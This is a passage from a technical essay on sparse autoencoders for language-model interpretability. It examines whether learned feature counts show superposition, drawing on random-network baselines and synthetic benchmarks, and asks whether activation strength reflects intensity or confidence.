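The L1 penalty is therefore 29 per cent lower for the pairs. The encoder can also produce this code if its weights for a pair are √2(dᵢ + dⱼ) and its bias is −√2. The result after the ReLU is then √2 when both features are active and 0 when only one is. A large enough autoencoder would get a lower loss by learning the 528 pairs, and a human rater could understand every one of them. The count of interpretable features would exceed 512 even though the layer has only 33 features. With 86 features there would be 3,655 pairs, slightly more than the number of learned features that Bricken and colleagues kept.

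The pairs would also form clusters. Two pairs that share a member have directions 60 degrees apart, while pairs that share none are perpendicular. All the pairs containing "physics" would therefore lie close together, much like the groups of related directions in the real dictionaries. Clustering alone therefore can't show whether the extra features are in the network or only in the dictionary.

Agreement between models doesn't settle this either. Bricken and colleagues compared the dictionary with one from their second copy of the model, matching each learned feature to the one in the other dictionary whose activations correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, so the learned features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But two models that both represent "the" and "physics" would yield the same pairs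 under the same penalty. Both copies also learned from the same text, so separating the model's contribution from the text's requires a different control, such as a network with random weights.

### Why a model might need the pairs

Bricken and colleagues noted that their L1 penalty might be pushing the dictionary too far towards a separate entry for each combination of features, because such a code is sparser than one that combines separate features. They still thought that the model itself probably represents some combinations separately, because this allows sharper predictions.

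The paper's argument uses the fact that features in this model affect the logits almost linearly. If "the" and "physics" are separate features, the logits are the sum of two contributions, one that favours tokens that follow "the" and one that favours tokens common in physics. This sum misses anything that holds only for the combination. The paper gives the word "die" as a clear example, since it is a definite article in German but a verb or the singular of "dice" in English. Adding the usual effect of "die" to the usual effect of German text therefore predicts the next token badly, and a separate feature for "die in German" solves this problem.

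The published evidence is less decisive for "the". In the smallest dictionary, the learned feature for "the" in mathematical writing favours "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". Larger dictionaries have a feature for "the" in machine learning text, which favours "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in text on gravitation and field theory, which favours "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". But if one feature favoured nouns after "the" and another favoured the vocabulary of field theory, adding their effects would also put "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" among the most favoured words. A better test would approximate the effects of many such learned features as a contribution from the word plus a contribution from the subject, then check whether what this approximation leaves out improves the model's predictions.

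A one-layer model can learn which tokens usually follow a given word without using its MLP layer, because the word's vector also reaches the output directly through the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues made this point about learned features that seemed to fire on every instance of a single token. They could see no reason for the model to use MLP capacity on those features, and found that in larger dictionaries the features split into versions for different contexts. If the MLP layer mostly handles what simple addition can't, many of the combinations in it are probably real. That makes superposition more plausible, but it doesn't tell us whether there are 300 real combinations or 3,000.

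### Millions of learned features

Counts in larger models are far higher. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. Their three dictionaries had roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Many of the learned features were dead, especially in the largest dictionary.

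Better training methods have since reduced the share of dead features. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues that initialises the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary and trains dead features to reconstruct what the rest of the dictionary misses. Up to 90 per cent of the features in a very large dictionary can be dead without such measures, but the share was 7 per cent in a dictionary of 16 million features trained with them for GPT-4.

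| Model | Learned features | Share removed or dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model | 4,096 | 11% | 3,636 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The shares aren't strictly comparable. For the one-layer model, the figure includes the 292 very rare features. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a learned feature counted as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead even if it represented something real.

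Anthropic doesn't disclose the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, but it is certainly far below 12 million. If even one in a hundred of the remaining learned features were a distinct feature of the model, the model would very probably have more features than dimensions. Because the margin is so large, this is stronger evidence than the count from the one-layer model. It doesn't remove the problem of combinations, though, because the number of possible combinations also grows very quickly.

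Some of the growth in these dictionaries comes from features splitting. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. But Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so larger dictionaries seem to cover new subjects as well as divide existing ones more finely. Even the largest was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

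Whether a concept had a learned feature depended mainly on how often the concept occurred. Templeton and colleagues looked up 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that weren't dead. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

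This rule makes the totals hard to interpret as counts of what the model contains. The number of learned features grows with the size of the dictionary and shows no sign of levelling off. This could be because the model has far more than 12 million features, or because the dictionary can keep dividing the same features indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues point out that a concept without its own learned feature may still be present as a combination of others. For example, a learned feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A larger dictionary might give the city its own learned feature, which would raise the count by one without any change in the model.

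### A count that depends on the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this dependence directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asking whether a dictionary could be a unique and complete list of features that don't break down any further. They trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild each direction in a dictionary from a few simpler ones. Learned features often turned out to be combinations of learned features from a smaller dictionary, which is the pattern the 528 pairs would produce. They also moved learned features between dictionaries of different sizes, which showed that dictionaries can be incomplete. They advise researchers either to look for another way to identify basic units or to choose the dictionary size that suits the task.

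Their result weakens the feature count more than it weakens the case for superposition. The direction for "die in German" might well be close to a sum of the directions for "die" and for German, with a small remainder that carries the special prediction. Splitting it into those two parts would approximate the geometry well but leave out the special prediction, which is the reason the model needs the combination.

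A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general learned feature fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific one fires instead. It happens for the same reason as with pairs. If a particular word always begins with L, using one learned feature for both the word and its first letter is sparser than using two. The Arabic script feature in the one-layer model seems to show this. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and Bricken and colleagues found that another learned feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. A more accurate label for the first feature would be "Arabic script, with some exceptions".

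*A is for Absorption* (2024) used the first letters of words to measure splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise a given first letter from one learned feature, then from two, and so on. If an additional feature improved the classifier by more than a set amount, they counted the letter as split. By this test, L was split and N was not. Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser ones. Whether "begins with L" counts as one feature or two therefore depends partly on settings that researchers choose before training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a dictionary of chosen width and a pressure towards sparsity.

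Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of dictionaries and found that some learned features duplicate others, with almost identical directions. Duplication was worse among the learned features that contribute most to the total activation strength, and these were also less interpretable than the rest. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 learned features, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activation strength on each input. Ratings that give every learned feature equal weight, as Jermyn's did, may therefore make a dictionary look better than the features that contribute most to its activation strength are.

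### An effective number of features

If the raw count depends so much on the dictionary, one might try to weight each learned feature by how much the network uses it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, do this with Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is distributed. They add up the activation strength of each learned feature over many inputs and divide by the total for the whole dictionary, which gives its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

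F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four learned features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70 per cent of the total and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons N, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. They interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference.

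They first tested the measure on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, where it could also be calculated directly from the weights. The values they obtained through sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with the directly calculated ones. The measure doesn't find superposition everywhere. In small transformers that sort or reverse sequences, F stayed at or below the number of dimensions, and performance collapsed when the researchers compressed the networks further. They suggest that this is because the features in such tasks aren't sparse.

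In the first MLP layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 learned features were active at least sometimes, but the effective number was 5,600. Elsewhere the paper gives a peak of 10,000, which it describes as 20 times the number of neurons, for what appears to be the same layer. That ratio implies roughly 500 neurons, well below both 5,600 and 10,000.

The measure still depends on how the dictionary divides activations into features, which is the problem it was meant to solve. If all 528 pairs in the earlier example are equally common, the same activations give F = 528 with a dictionary of pairs and F = 33 with a dictionary of single features. In a 33-dimensional layer, the first result would indicate sixteenfold superposition and the second none. Bereska and colleagues checked whether F levels off as the dictionary grows, using small networks with 64 neurons. F levelled off when the L1 penalty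 was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept rising over the whole range they tested. Levelling off is reassuring but not conclusive, since F could also level off at 528 with a dictionary of pairs.

They recommend using F to compare networks analyzed with identical settings, and warn against treating it as a literal count. They suggest improving it by counting learned features separately only if they vary independently, since learned features that always occur together are probably fragments of a single feature. Their first attempt looked for such dependencies in the eigenvalues of a matrix recording which features occur together. They explain that it failed because the rank of the matrix can't exceed the number of neurons, so the method could never detect more features than neurons.

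## The same counts in random networks and random dictionaries

Any count of learned features needs a baseline. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds 3,000 interpretable features in a trained network and 3,000 in a copy with random weights. We can then infer little from the count about what the network learned, because the same procedure gives the same result without any training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which lenient statistics produced apparent brain activity in a dead salmon.) Researchers apply one method to the trained network and to B random ones, and score every result in the same way. The p-value is

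p = (1 + R) ÷ (1 + B)

where R is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If none of 19 random networks does, p is 1/20, or 0.05.

### Shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues ran an early version of this control. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the learned features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, but the researchers couldn't work out why they fired on those parts and not others. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

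The shuffled model has single-token features because it still has a vector for each token, and that vector, though meaningless, is the same every time the token occurs. "Span" therefore produces a recognisable pattern in the 512 neurons even after passing through random weights. Since vocabularies usually have tens of thousands of tokens, single-token features alone could outnumber the neurons. They would also do well with a human rater. Under the rubric Jermyn used for the original count, a single-token feature could get up to 11 of the 14 points, because only three points depended on the tokens a feature promotes.

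So a raw feature count could exceed 512 in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues reported a difference in the kind of feature rather than the number. They relied on their own judgement for this, though they published the features for readers to inspect.

### How automated scoring works

Human ratings are too slow for comparing dozens of networks, so later studies used language models as raters. One model reads passages where a learned feature is strongly active and writes a short description of the feature. A model then uses only this description to predict where the feature is active in other text. Better predictions give a higher score.

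In Bills and colleagues' original method, the model predicts the activation strength on every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced versions that need less compute and have yes-or-no answers. In "detection", the model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In "fuzzing", it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activate the feature. Some studies report accuracy, and others report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures if the test has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For comparison, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports accuracies between 0.565 and 0.667 for neurons in ordinary transformers.

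Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores mix the quality of the feature with the quality of the explanation. The method also favours simple features. An explanation like "fires on the token 'span'" allows almost perfect predictions, while a subtle feature may score badly because nobody can describe it in a sentence.

### Pythia with random weights

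Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Fully randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, matched in the same way |
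| Partly randomised | Random, as above | Trained |
| Untrained | Pythia's own starting values | Pythia's own starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers at every occurrence |

They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several depths, mostly with 64 learned features per dimension and 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each dictionary and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score them by fuzzing.

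In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, which fits the one-layer result, where Heap and colleagues note that automated scores had also separated trained from random weights.

The noise control rules out the explanation that the rater accepts everything. It also suggests that the scores depend on tokens having consistent vectors, since trained layers scored near chance without them, while even random layers scored well when tokens had them.

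One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each learned feature, Heap and colleagues took its most strongly activating examples and calculated the share qₜ of the total activation strength that fell on each distinct token t. They then computed the entropy

−Σ qₜ ln qₜ

A feature that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 16 different tokens has an entropy of ln 16, or about 2.8. In trained networks the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise. High entropy alone proves little, because the noise control also had high entropy at every depth, and its learned features fired on many tokens for no describable reason. Only the trained networks combined high interpretability scores with rising entropy.

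A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* also explained the similar scores by saying that single-token features are the easiest to describe. Another reply blamed the evaluation methods and predicted that features from random networks would turn out much worse on inspection.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B. The trained network scored only slightly higher than the random one on automated interpretability but clearly higher on sparse probing, which measures how well a few learned features can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. *SAEBench* warns that ordinary classifiers also do worse on a random network's activations, so the gap may not reflect the dictionaries. This caveat matters for comparing autoencoders, but less for finding out whether training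 put something in the network. The random network scored higher on a third measure, Targeted Probe Perturbation, but Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that measure unreliable and advised against using it.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which shares three authors with the Pythia study, instead looks at how learned features connect. It measures how strongly each feature in a layer's output responds to small changes in each feature in the layer's input. These connections were always sparser in trained networks than in random ones. The difference was smaller, but still present, with ordinary sparse autoencoders.

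### Sparse text or sparse layers

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high scores in random networks. Text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create such a structure themselves.

Preservation needs very little. If an activation vector is a sum of features, x = Σ fᵢdᵢ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = Σ fᵢ(Wdᵢ)

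The features and their strengths stay the same and only the directions change. A ReLU breaks this equality, but the structure can remain. In a small demonstration, Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a random two-layer network. The three directions were slightly clearer in the output than in the input.

Heap and colleagues fed pure Gaussian noise into a random two-layer network to test whether random layers can also create sparse structure. Sparse autoencoders could rebuild the outputs from almost as few directions as when the inputs contained real sparse features. Passing word vectors through a random network also made them easier to rebuild from a few directions. The paper leaves open which mechanism matters more in transformers.

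They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that text differs from chess because its concepts are often already sparse in the input. A rare word is a single token, but a network has to work out a knight fork from the relation between pieces. This favours the view that the interpretable features in random networks come from sparsity preserved from the input, although random layers may still make the activations look sparser.

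The two explanations have different implications for superposition. If random layers preserve the sparse structure of text, a random network with 50,000 token directions in a few thousand dimensions is already in superposition, in the minimal sense that it has more features than dimensions. But those features come from the vocabulary, and the network doesn't use them. If random layers create sparse structure, a dictionary can fit activations well even where there are no features to find.

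### Random dictionaries in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Their main experiments used one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 learned features for 2,304 dimensions. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random and trained only the activation thresholds and the dictionary. In a looser version, they let the dictionary directions change but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

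In the paper's headline results, these constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 on probing with a single learned feature, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. The editing test might, for example, replace some of the activation strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit would change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its output for the language spoken there as French.

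Each headline figure comes from whichever constrained version did best on that measure. The full results for one common type of autoencoder are less even:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

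The version that nearly matches full training on reconstruction and editing is also the least random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature direction is nearly perpendicular to a given random one. Training could therefore give each dictionary entry an overlap of about 0.6 with a useful feature, compared with a typical overlap of 0.02 between two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random dictionary has practically no chance of starting with an entry whose cosine to a given feature is at least 0.8. This rules out a close match at the start, but training could still produce the partial overlap of 0.6.

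The high interpretability scores have a similar explanation. They depend on when a learned feature fires. The encoder determines this, and it could learn freely in both versions with random or nearly random directions. When the encoder was random, only about 30 per cent of learned features scored above 0.7. That share is still surprisingly high for random weights, but Gemma's training may have grouped related text together, so that a random direction picks out some of it.

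Over three runs per setting, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of the 60 comparisons of probing and editing, so "match" is too strong a word for the overall result. But the gaps are small enough that a good score alone is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

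### Dictionaries tested on known features

With artificial data, researchers can check whether an autoencoder has learned the true feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 dictionary entries, one per feature. When all features were equally common, TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of learned features active on each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

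The researchers then made the feature frequencies uneven, as they are in real text. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma. There, its constrained versions also remained competitive with the fully trained version.

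This test was hard because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 typically produce a false reading of around 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger but milder setting, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average, where the same estimate gives a false reading of about 0.21. It also added correlations and hierarchies, so that a feature for "golden retriever", for example, could be active only when "dog" was.

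They gave the autoencoders 4,096 entries because they assumed that real dictionaries also have fewer entries than the model has features. They then tested how well each learned feature detected the closest known feature, using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that are detected. The best autoencoder scored about 0.88. Simple linear classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Linear classifiers could therefore extract information that the autoencoders missed.

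One type, matching pursuit, selects learned features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. As the researchers increased the overlap between features, its reconstructions improved but its recovery of the true features got worse. Bricken and colleagues had worried about this kind of problem when they chose a weak encoder over more powerful methods.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their data can support only part of this conclusion. The benchmark's features were linear by construction, so it shows that autoencoders can fail even when the hypothesis is true. The autoencoders' failures on real models are therefore not good evidence against the hypothesis, but the benchmark can't show that the hypothesis is true of those models.

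### More features than dimensions, but how many?

The artificial data also show why an unreliable count needn't make superposition less likely. Even the weaker autoencoders in the test by Korznikov and colleagues recovered more than 200 true features in a space of 100 dimensions. Those matches were enough to show that there were more features than dimensions, even though the autoencoders missed over 90 per cent of the features. With a real model, though, nobody has a list of the true features, so nobody can tell which dictionary entries match them.

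High interpretability scores can't replace that list, since random networks and partly random dictionaries can also produce them. A more informative count would exclude single-token features and subtract the number of interpretable features that the same procedure finds in random copies of the network. Combinations such as "the in physics" would still be a problem.

These experiments make interpretability weaker evidence that training created the learned features, but none of them found a language model with only as many features as dimensions. Bricken and colleagues had already pointed to the sensible effects of learned features on the model's predictions, a kind of evidence that patterns in the text can't produce.

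## Activation strength as intensity or confidence

A feature count treats each learned feature as either active or inactive on a token, but activation strength can take any value from zero upwards. The second observation that Bricken and colleagues cited is that this strength seems to correspond to "intensity" or "confidence". This observation bears mainly on the linear representation hypothesis.

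### Scoring tokens without the autoencoder

Testing the claim requires a measure of the property that doesn't come from the autoencoder. The researchers built one for four learned features in their one-layer model, which seemed to represent Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64. They picked these four because a computer can easily check for the characters involved, so they may not be typical of the dictionary. Each token receives the score

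log [P(s | context) / P(s)]

Here s is a string that ends at the token, P(s) is its probability in the training text, and P(s | context) is its probability in the proposed kind of text. A positive score means the string is more likely in that kind of text than in the training text overall. Since earlier tokens can affect an activation, the researchers tried strings of different lengths and kept the highest score.

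They estimated P(s) by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in the string. For base64, they gave each of the 64 characters a probability of 1/64, so the two-character token "Qg" has a probability of 1/4,096. If "Qg" makes up one in a million training tokens, the ratio is about 244 and its natural logarithm, the score, is 5.5. If "the" makes up 3 per cent of tokens, its score is about −9. For DNA, they gave A, T, C and G a probability of 1/4 each.

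Arabic and Hebrew have their own blocks of characters, which makes it easier to estimate the probability that a given string is in the script. Bayes' rule turns this into the required ratio:

P(s | Arabic) / P(s) = P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, so any string consisting entirely of Arabic characters scores about ln(1/0.0013), or 6.6. A string with any other character scores far below zero. The score is therefore practically a yes-or-no test, except for tokens that contain only part of a character.

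### From the weakest activations to the strongest

Bricken and colleagues sorted the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires by activation strength. Overall, 81 per cent of these tokens are in Arabic script. The share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where the strength is above 5.

Arabic is very rare in the training text, so a share of 25 per cent means that even the weakest activations raise the odds that a token is Arabic about 250-fold. Activations above 5 raise them about 38,000-fold. If half of the training text had been Arabic, and the feature's firing rates on Arabic and on other text had each stayed the same, over 99 per cent of the weakest activations would have been on Arabic tokens.

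Counting tokens also gives a barely active token the same weight as a strongly active one. The researchers therefore used an expected-value plot, from earlier work by Cammarata and colleagues, which weights each token by its activation strength. If the Arabic tokens had an average strength of 4 and the other 19 per cent had an average of 0.5, the non-Arabic tokens would supply only 3 per cent of the total activation. In the actual plot, most of the activation came from Arabic script. This weighting suits a one-layer model because doubling an activation roughly doubles its effect on the logits.

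All these figures measure specificity, which is how reliably the property is present when the feature fires. Sensitivity is how reliably the feature fires when the property is present. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that researchers use several criteria for calling a unit monosemantic, including one close to specificity and one close to sensitivity, and that a unit can pass one and fail another. The Arabic feature does better on specificity than on sensitivity. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two tokens, for example, the feature usually fires only on the second, and another learned feature fires on the first. Bricken and colleagues cared more about specificity because it matters more for ruling out polysemanticity.

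A correlation between activation strength and the score takes both into account:

| Learned feature | Correlation | Known reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The score misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other learned features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another learned feature fires on the first part of split Hebrew characters |
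| Base64 | 0.38 | The score also marks hexadecimal strings, which have their own learned feature |

A low correlation need not count against a feature. Suppose a learned feature fires only on base64 and always at the same strength, but covers only a fraction q of the tokens that a yes-or-no test marks as base64. For a rare property, the correlation is about √q, so it would be about 0.38 if the test marked seven times as many tokens as the feature covered. Bricken and colleagues think the figure for base64 is low mostly because the score is too broad.

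Variation in activation strength also lowers the correlation. If a learned feature detected Arabic perfectly, but with strengths spread evenly between zero and some maximum, its correlation with a yes-or-no score would be only 0.87. These correlations therefore show how well a feature detects a property, but give little evidence about whether differences in strength mean anything.

### Two meanings of a strong activation

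Intensity is how much of a property is present, while confidence is how probable it is that the property is present. The two can differ when a property has degrees, as negative opinion does. "The film was slightly disappointing" and "This is the worst film ever made" are both clearly negative, but the second is more intense. If activation strength represents intensity, a feature for negative opinion should activate more strongly on the second sentence. If it represents confidence, the feature should activate about equally on both, and weakly on text that could still turn out to be positive, such as "I can't say that I".

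A character either is or isn't Arabic, so the rise from 25 to 98 per cent can't reflect intensity. It is consistent with strength representing confidence, and so are the results for DNA. All ten random examples with strengths above 6 were DNA sequences. The DNA feature sometimes fails to fire on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. Confidence would explain this, because "CAT" could easily be a word, and each further token made up of A, T, C and G makes that reading less likely. The researchers noticed this pattern in examples but did not plot strength against sequence length.

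Neither the human nor the automated ratings separate intensity from confidence. In Jermyn's ratings, higher intervals of activation strength were more consistent with his interpretations than lower ones, so strong activations are more reliable, but the ratings don't show why. The automated test compared Claude's predicted ranking of activation strengths with the actual one, and half of its examples came from across the range of strengths. Bills and colleagues had used only the strongest examples and random text, which mostly tests whether a model can tell strong activations from zero. Because the automated test covered the whole range, the fact that Claude did better on learned features than on neurons suggests that the explanations contain some information about strength. A high predicted value could still reflect either intensity or confidence.

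To separate intensity from confidence, raters could score a set of film reviews twice, once for how negative each review is and once for how certain they are that it is negative. If activation strength rose with the negativity rating among reviews with the same certainty rating, it would represent intensity.

### Why training would produce graded activations

Ignoring a rescaling step before the output, a learned feature in the one-layer model changes each token's logit by its activation strength times a fixed logit weight for that token. Probabilities depend on the exponentials of the logits, so if the weight is 0.4, an activation of 1 multiplies the token's odds relative to a token the feature doesn't affect by e^0.4, or about 1.5. An activation of 6 multiplies them by e^2.4, or about 11. Since the weight is the same on every input, the feature can have a larger effect on a token's logit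 only by being more active.

Because of this, the model can lower its loss by varying the strength with the evidence. Suppose that in half of the relevant cases the next token has a 25 per cent chance of being Arabic, and in the other half a 98 per cent chance. If the feature always fires with the same strength, the model's best prediction is the average, 61.5 per cent, and its average loss for predicting whether the next token is Arabic is 0.67. If the strength can differ between the two cases, the model can predict the correct probability in each, and the loss falls to 0.33. Bricken and colleagues used a similar argument to justify their score. They expected training to make activations track log-likelihoods because features affect the logits linearly.

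The same argument applies to intensity. If "terrible" follows very negative reviews more often than mildly negative ones, the model should activate the feature more strongly on very negative text, even when both reviews are clearly negative. In this model, training rewards representing either confidence or intensity when doing so improves the prediction.

A network with a separate dimension for every feature would benefit just as much from graded activations. Someone who thought the layer had only 512 features should therefore still expect activation strength to reflect intensity or confidence, so this observation barely helps decide between that view and superposition.

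The Arabic feature provides some support for linear representation. When Bricken and colleagues removed its contribution from the activations, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse both at the highest activation strengths and at about half that level, and the effect was larger at the highest. The result could have been different, because a network could use different lengths along one direction for different properties, so that an activation of 2 meant Hebrew and an activation of 6 meant Arabic. But the support is limited, because an almost linear path to the output makes the effect grow with the activation anyway. For deeper models, they say that this must be true for small enough changes, but that for larger ones it relies on conjectures and heuristic arguments.

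### Why superposition makes weak activations unreliable

Under superposition, interference from other features is easy to mistake for a real but weak activation. If the interference comes from many largely independent features, it roughly follows a normal distribution.

Suppose the true strength of a feature for Arabic script is always either 0 or 4, with nothing in between, and interference adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With Arabic at 0.13 per cent of tokens, Bayes' rule gives the share of Arabic tokens at each reading:

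| Reading | Share of tokens in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 99.5% |

An Arabic token is more likely than a non-Arabic one to produce a reading of 3. But non-Arabic tokens are almost 800 times as common, so most readings of 3 still come from them. A reading therefore has to be larger to be trustworthy when the feature is rarer.

The table looks like the pattern that Bricken and colleagues found, although this imaginary feature is only ever present or absent. The odds rise exponentially with the reading, as they would if the network represented the logarithm of the odds. A rising share of correct tokens is therefore compatible with a network that represents confidence, and also with one that represents a yes or no and reads it back with errors. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look at how activation strength varies among tokens that really are Arabic.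 The variation should depend on which other features are active if it is due to interference, and on how much evidence the earlier text provides if it represents confidence.

### Faulty scores, tilted directions and second meanings

Some of the apparent mistakes come from the score. Bricken and colleagues displayed cases in which the DNA feature and its score disagreed, and in all but two of them the feature was responding to DNA that the score had missed. One example was "TGG AGT", which the score rejected because of the space. Another was the marker "5'-", which isn't DNA itself but often comes before a sequence. Turning the feature off there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. The scores for Arabic and Hebrew also count shared punctuation as foreign, which is the only reason some strong activations of the Hebrew feature seem to be mistakes.

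Bad scores can't fully explain the weak activations, since the Hebrew feature also fires weakly on other languages with their own scripts. The researchers suggest that a learned feature might lie at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find. Suppose the layer has two features with perpendicular directions, and the encoder reads along a direction 15 degrees from the first, tilted towards the second. It picks up 97 per cent of the first feature's strength and 26 per cent of the second's. When only the second feature is active, with strength 4, the reading is about 1. Weak activations would then be a mixture of both features, while a reading of 6 would almost certainly come from the first. Superposition produces the same pattern, but here the directions in the network don't overlap and the error comes entirely from the autoencoder.

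The Arabic feature in the second copy of the one-layer model is more specific at strengths between 0 and 1 than the original, so at least some of the errors at low strengths are avoidable in a one-layer model. But the copies differ in both the model and the autoencoder, so we can't tell from this comparison which one causes the errors. Training several autoencoders on the same activations would help separate the two causes, because accidental tilts should differ between autoencoders while interference in the model would stay the same.

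Templeton and colleagues found that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without much increase in reconstruction error. But the error would barely change even if the weak activations were meaningful, because removing an activation of 0.5 adds only about 0.25 to the squared error, compared with 36 for an activation of 6. The effect on the model's predictions would be a better test of whether weak activations matter.

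Weak activations on unrelated text could also come from a second meaning of the feature, which the same test could reveal. Removing them should make the model's predictions on that text worse if the model uses them for something else, but should leave the predictions unchanged or improve them if the activations are just errors. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some polysemanticity in low activations. An expected-value plot can easily make it look negligible, but a second meaning that contributes 3 per cent of a feature's total activation could still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it occurs.

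### Ratings in larger models

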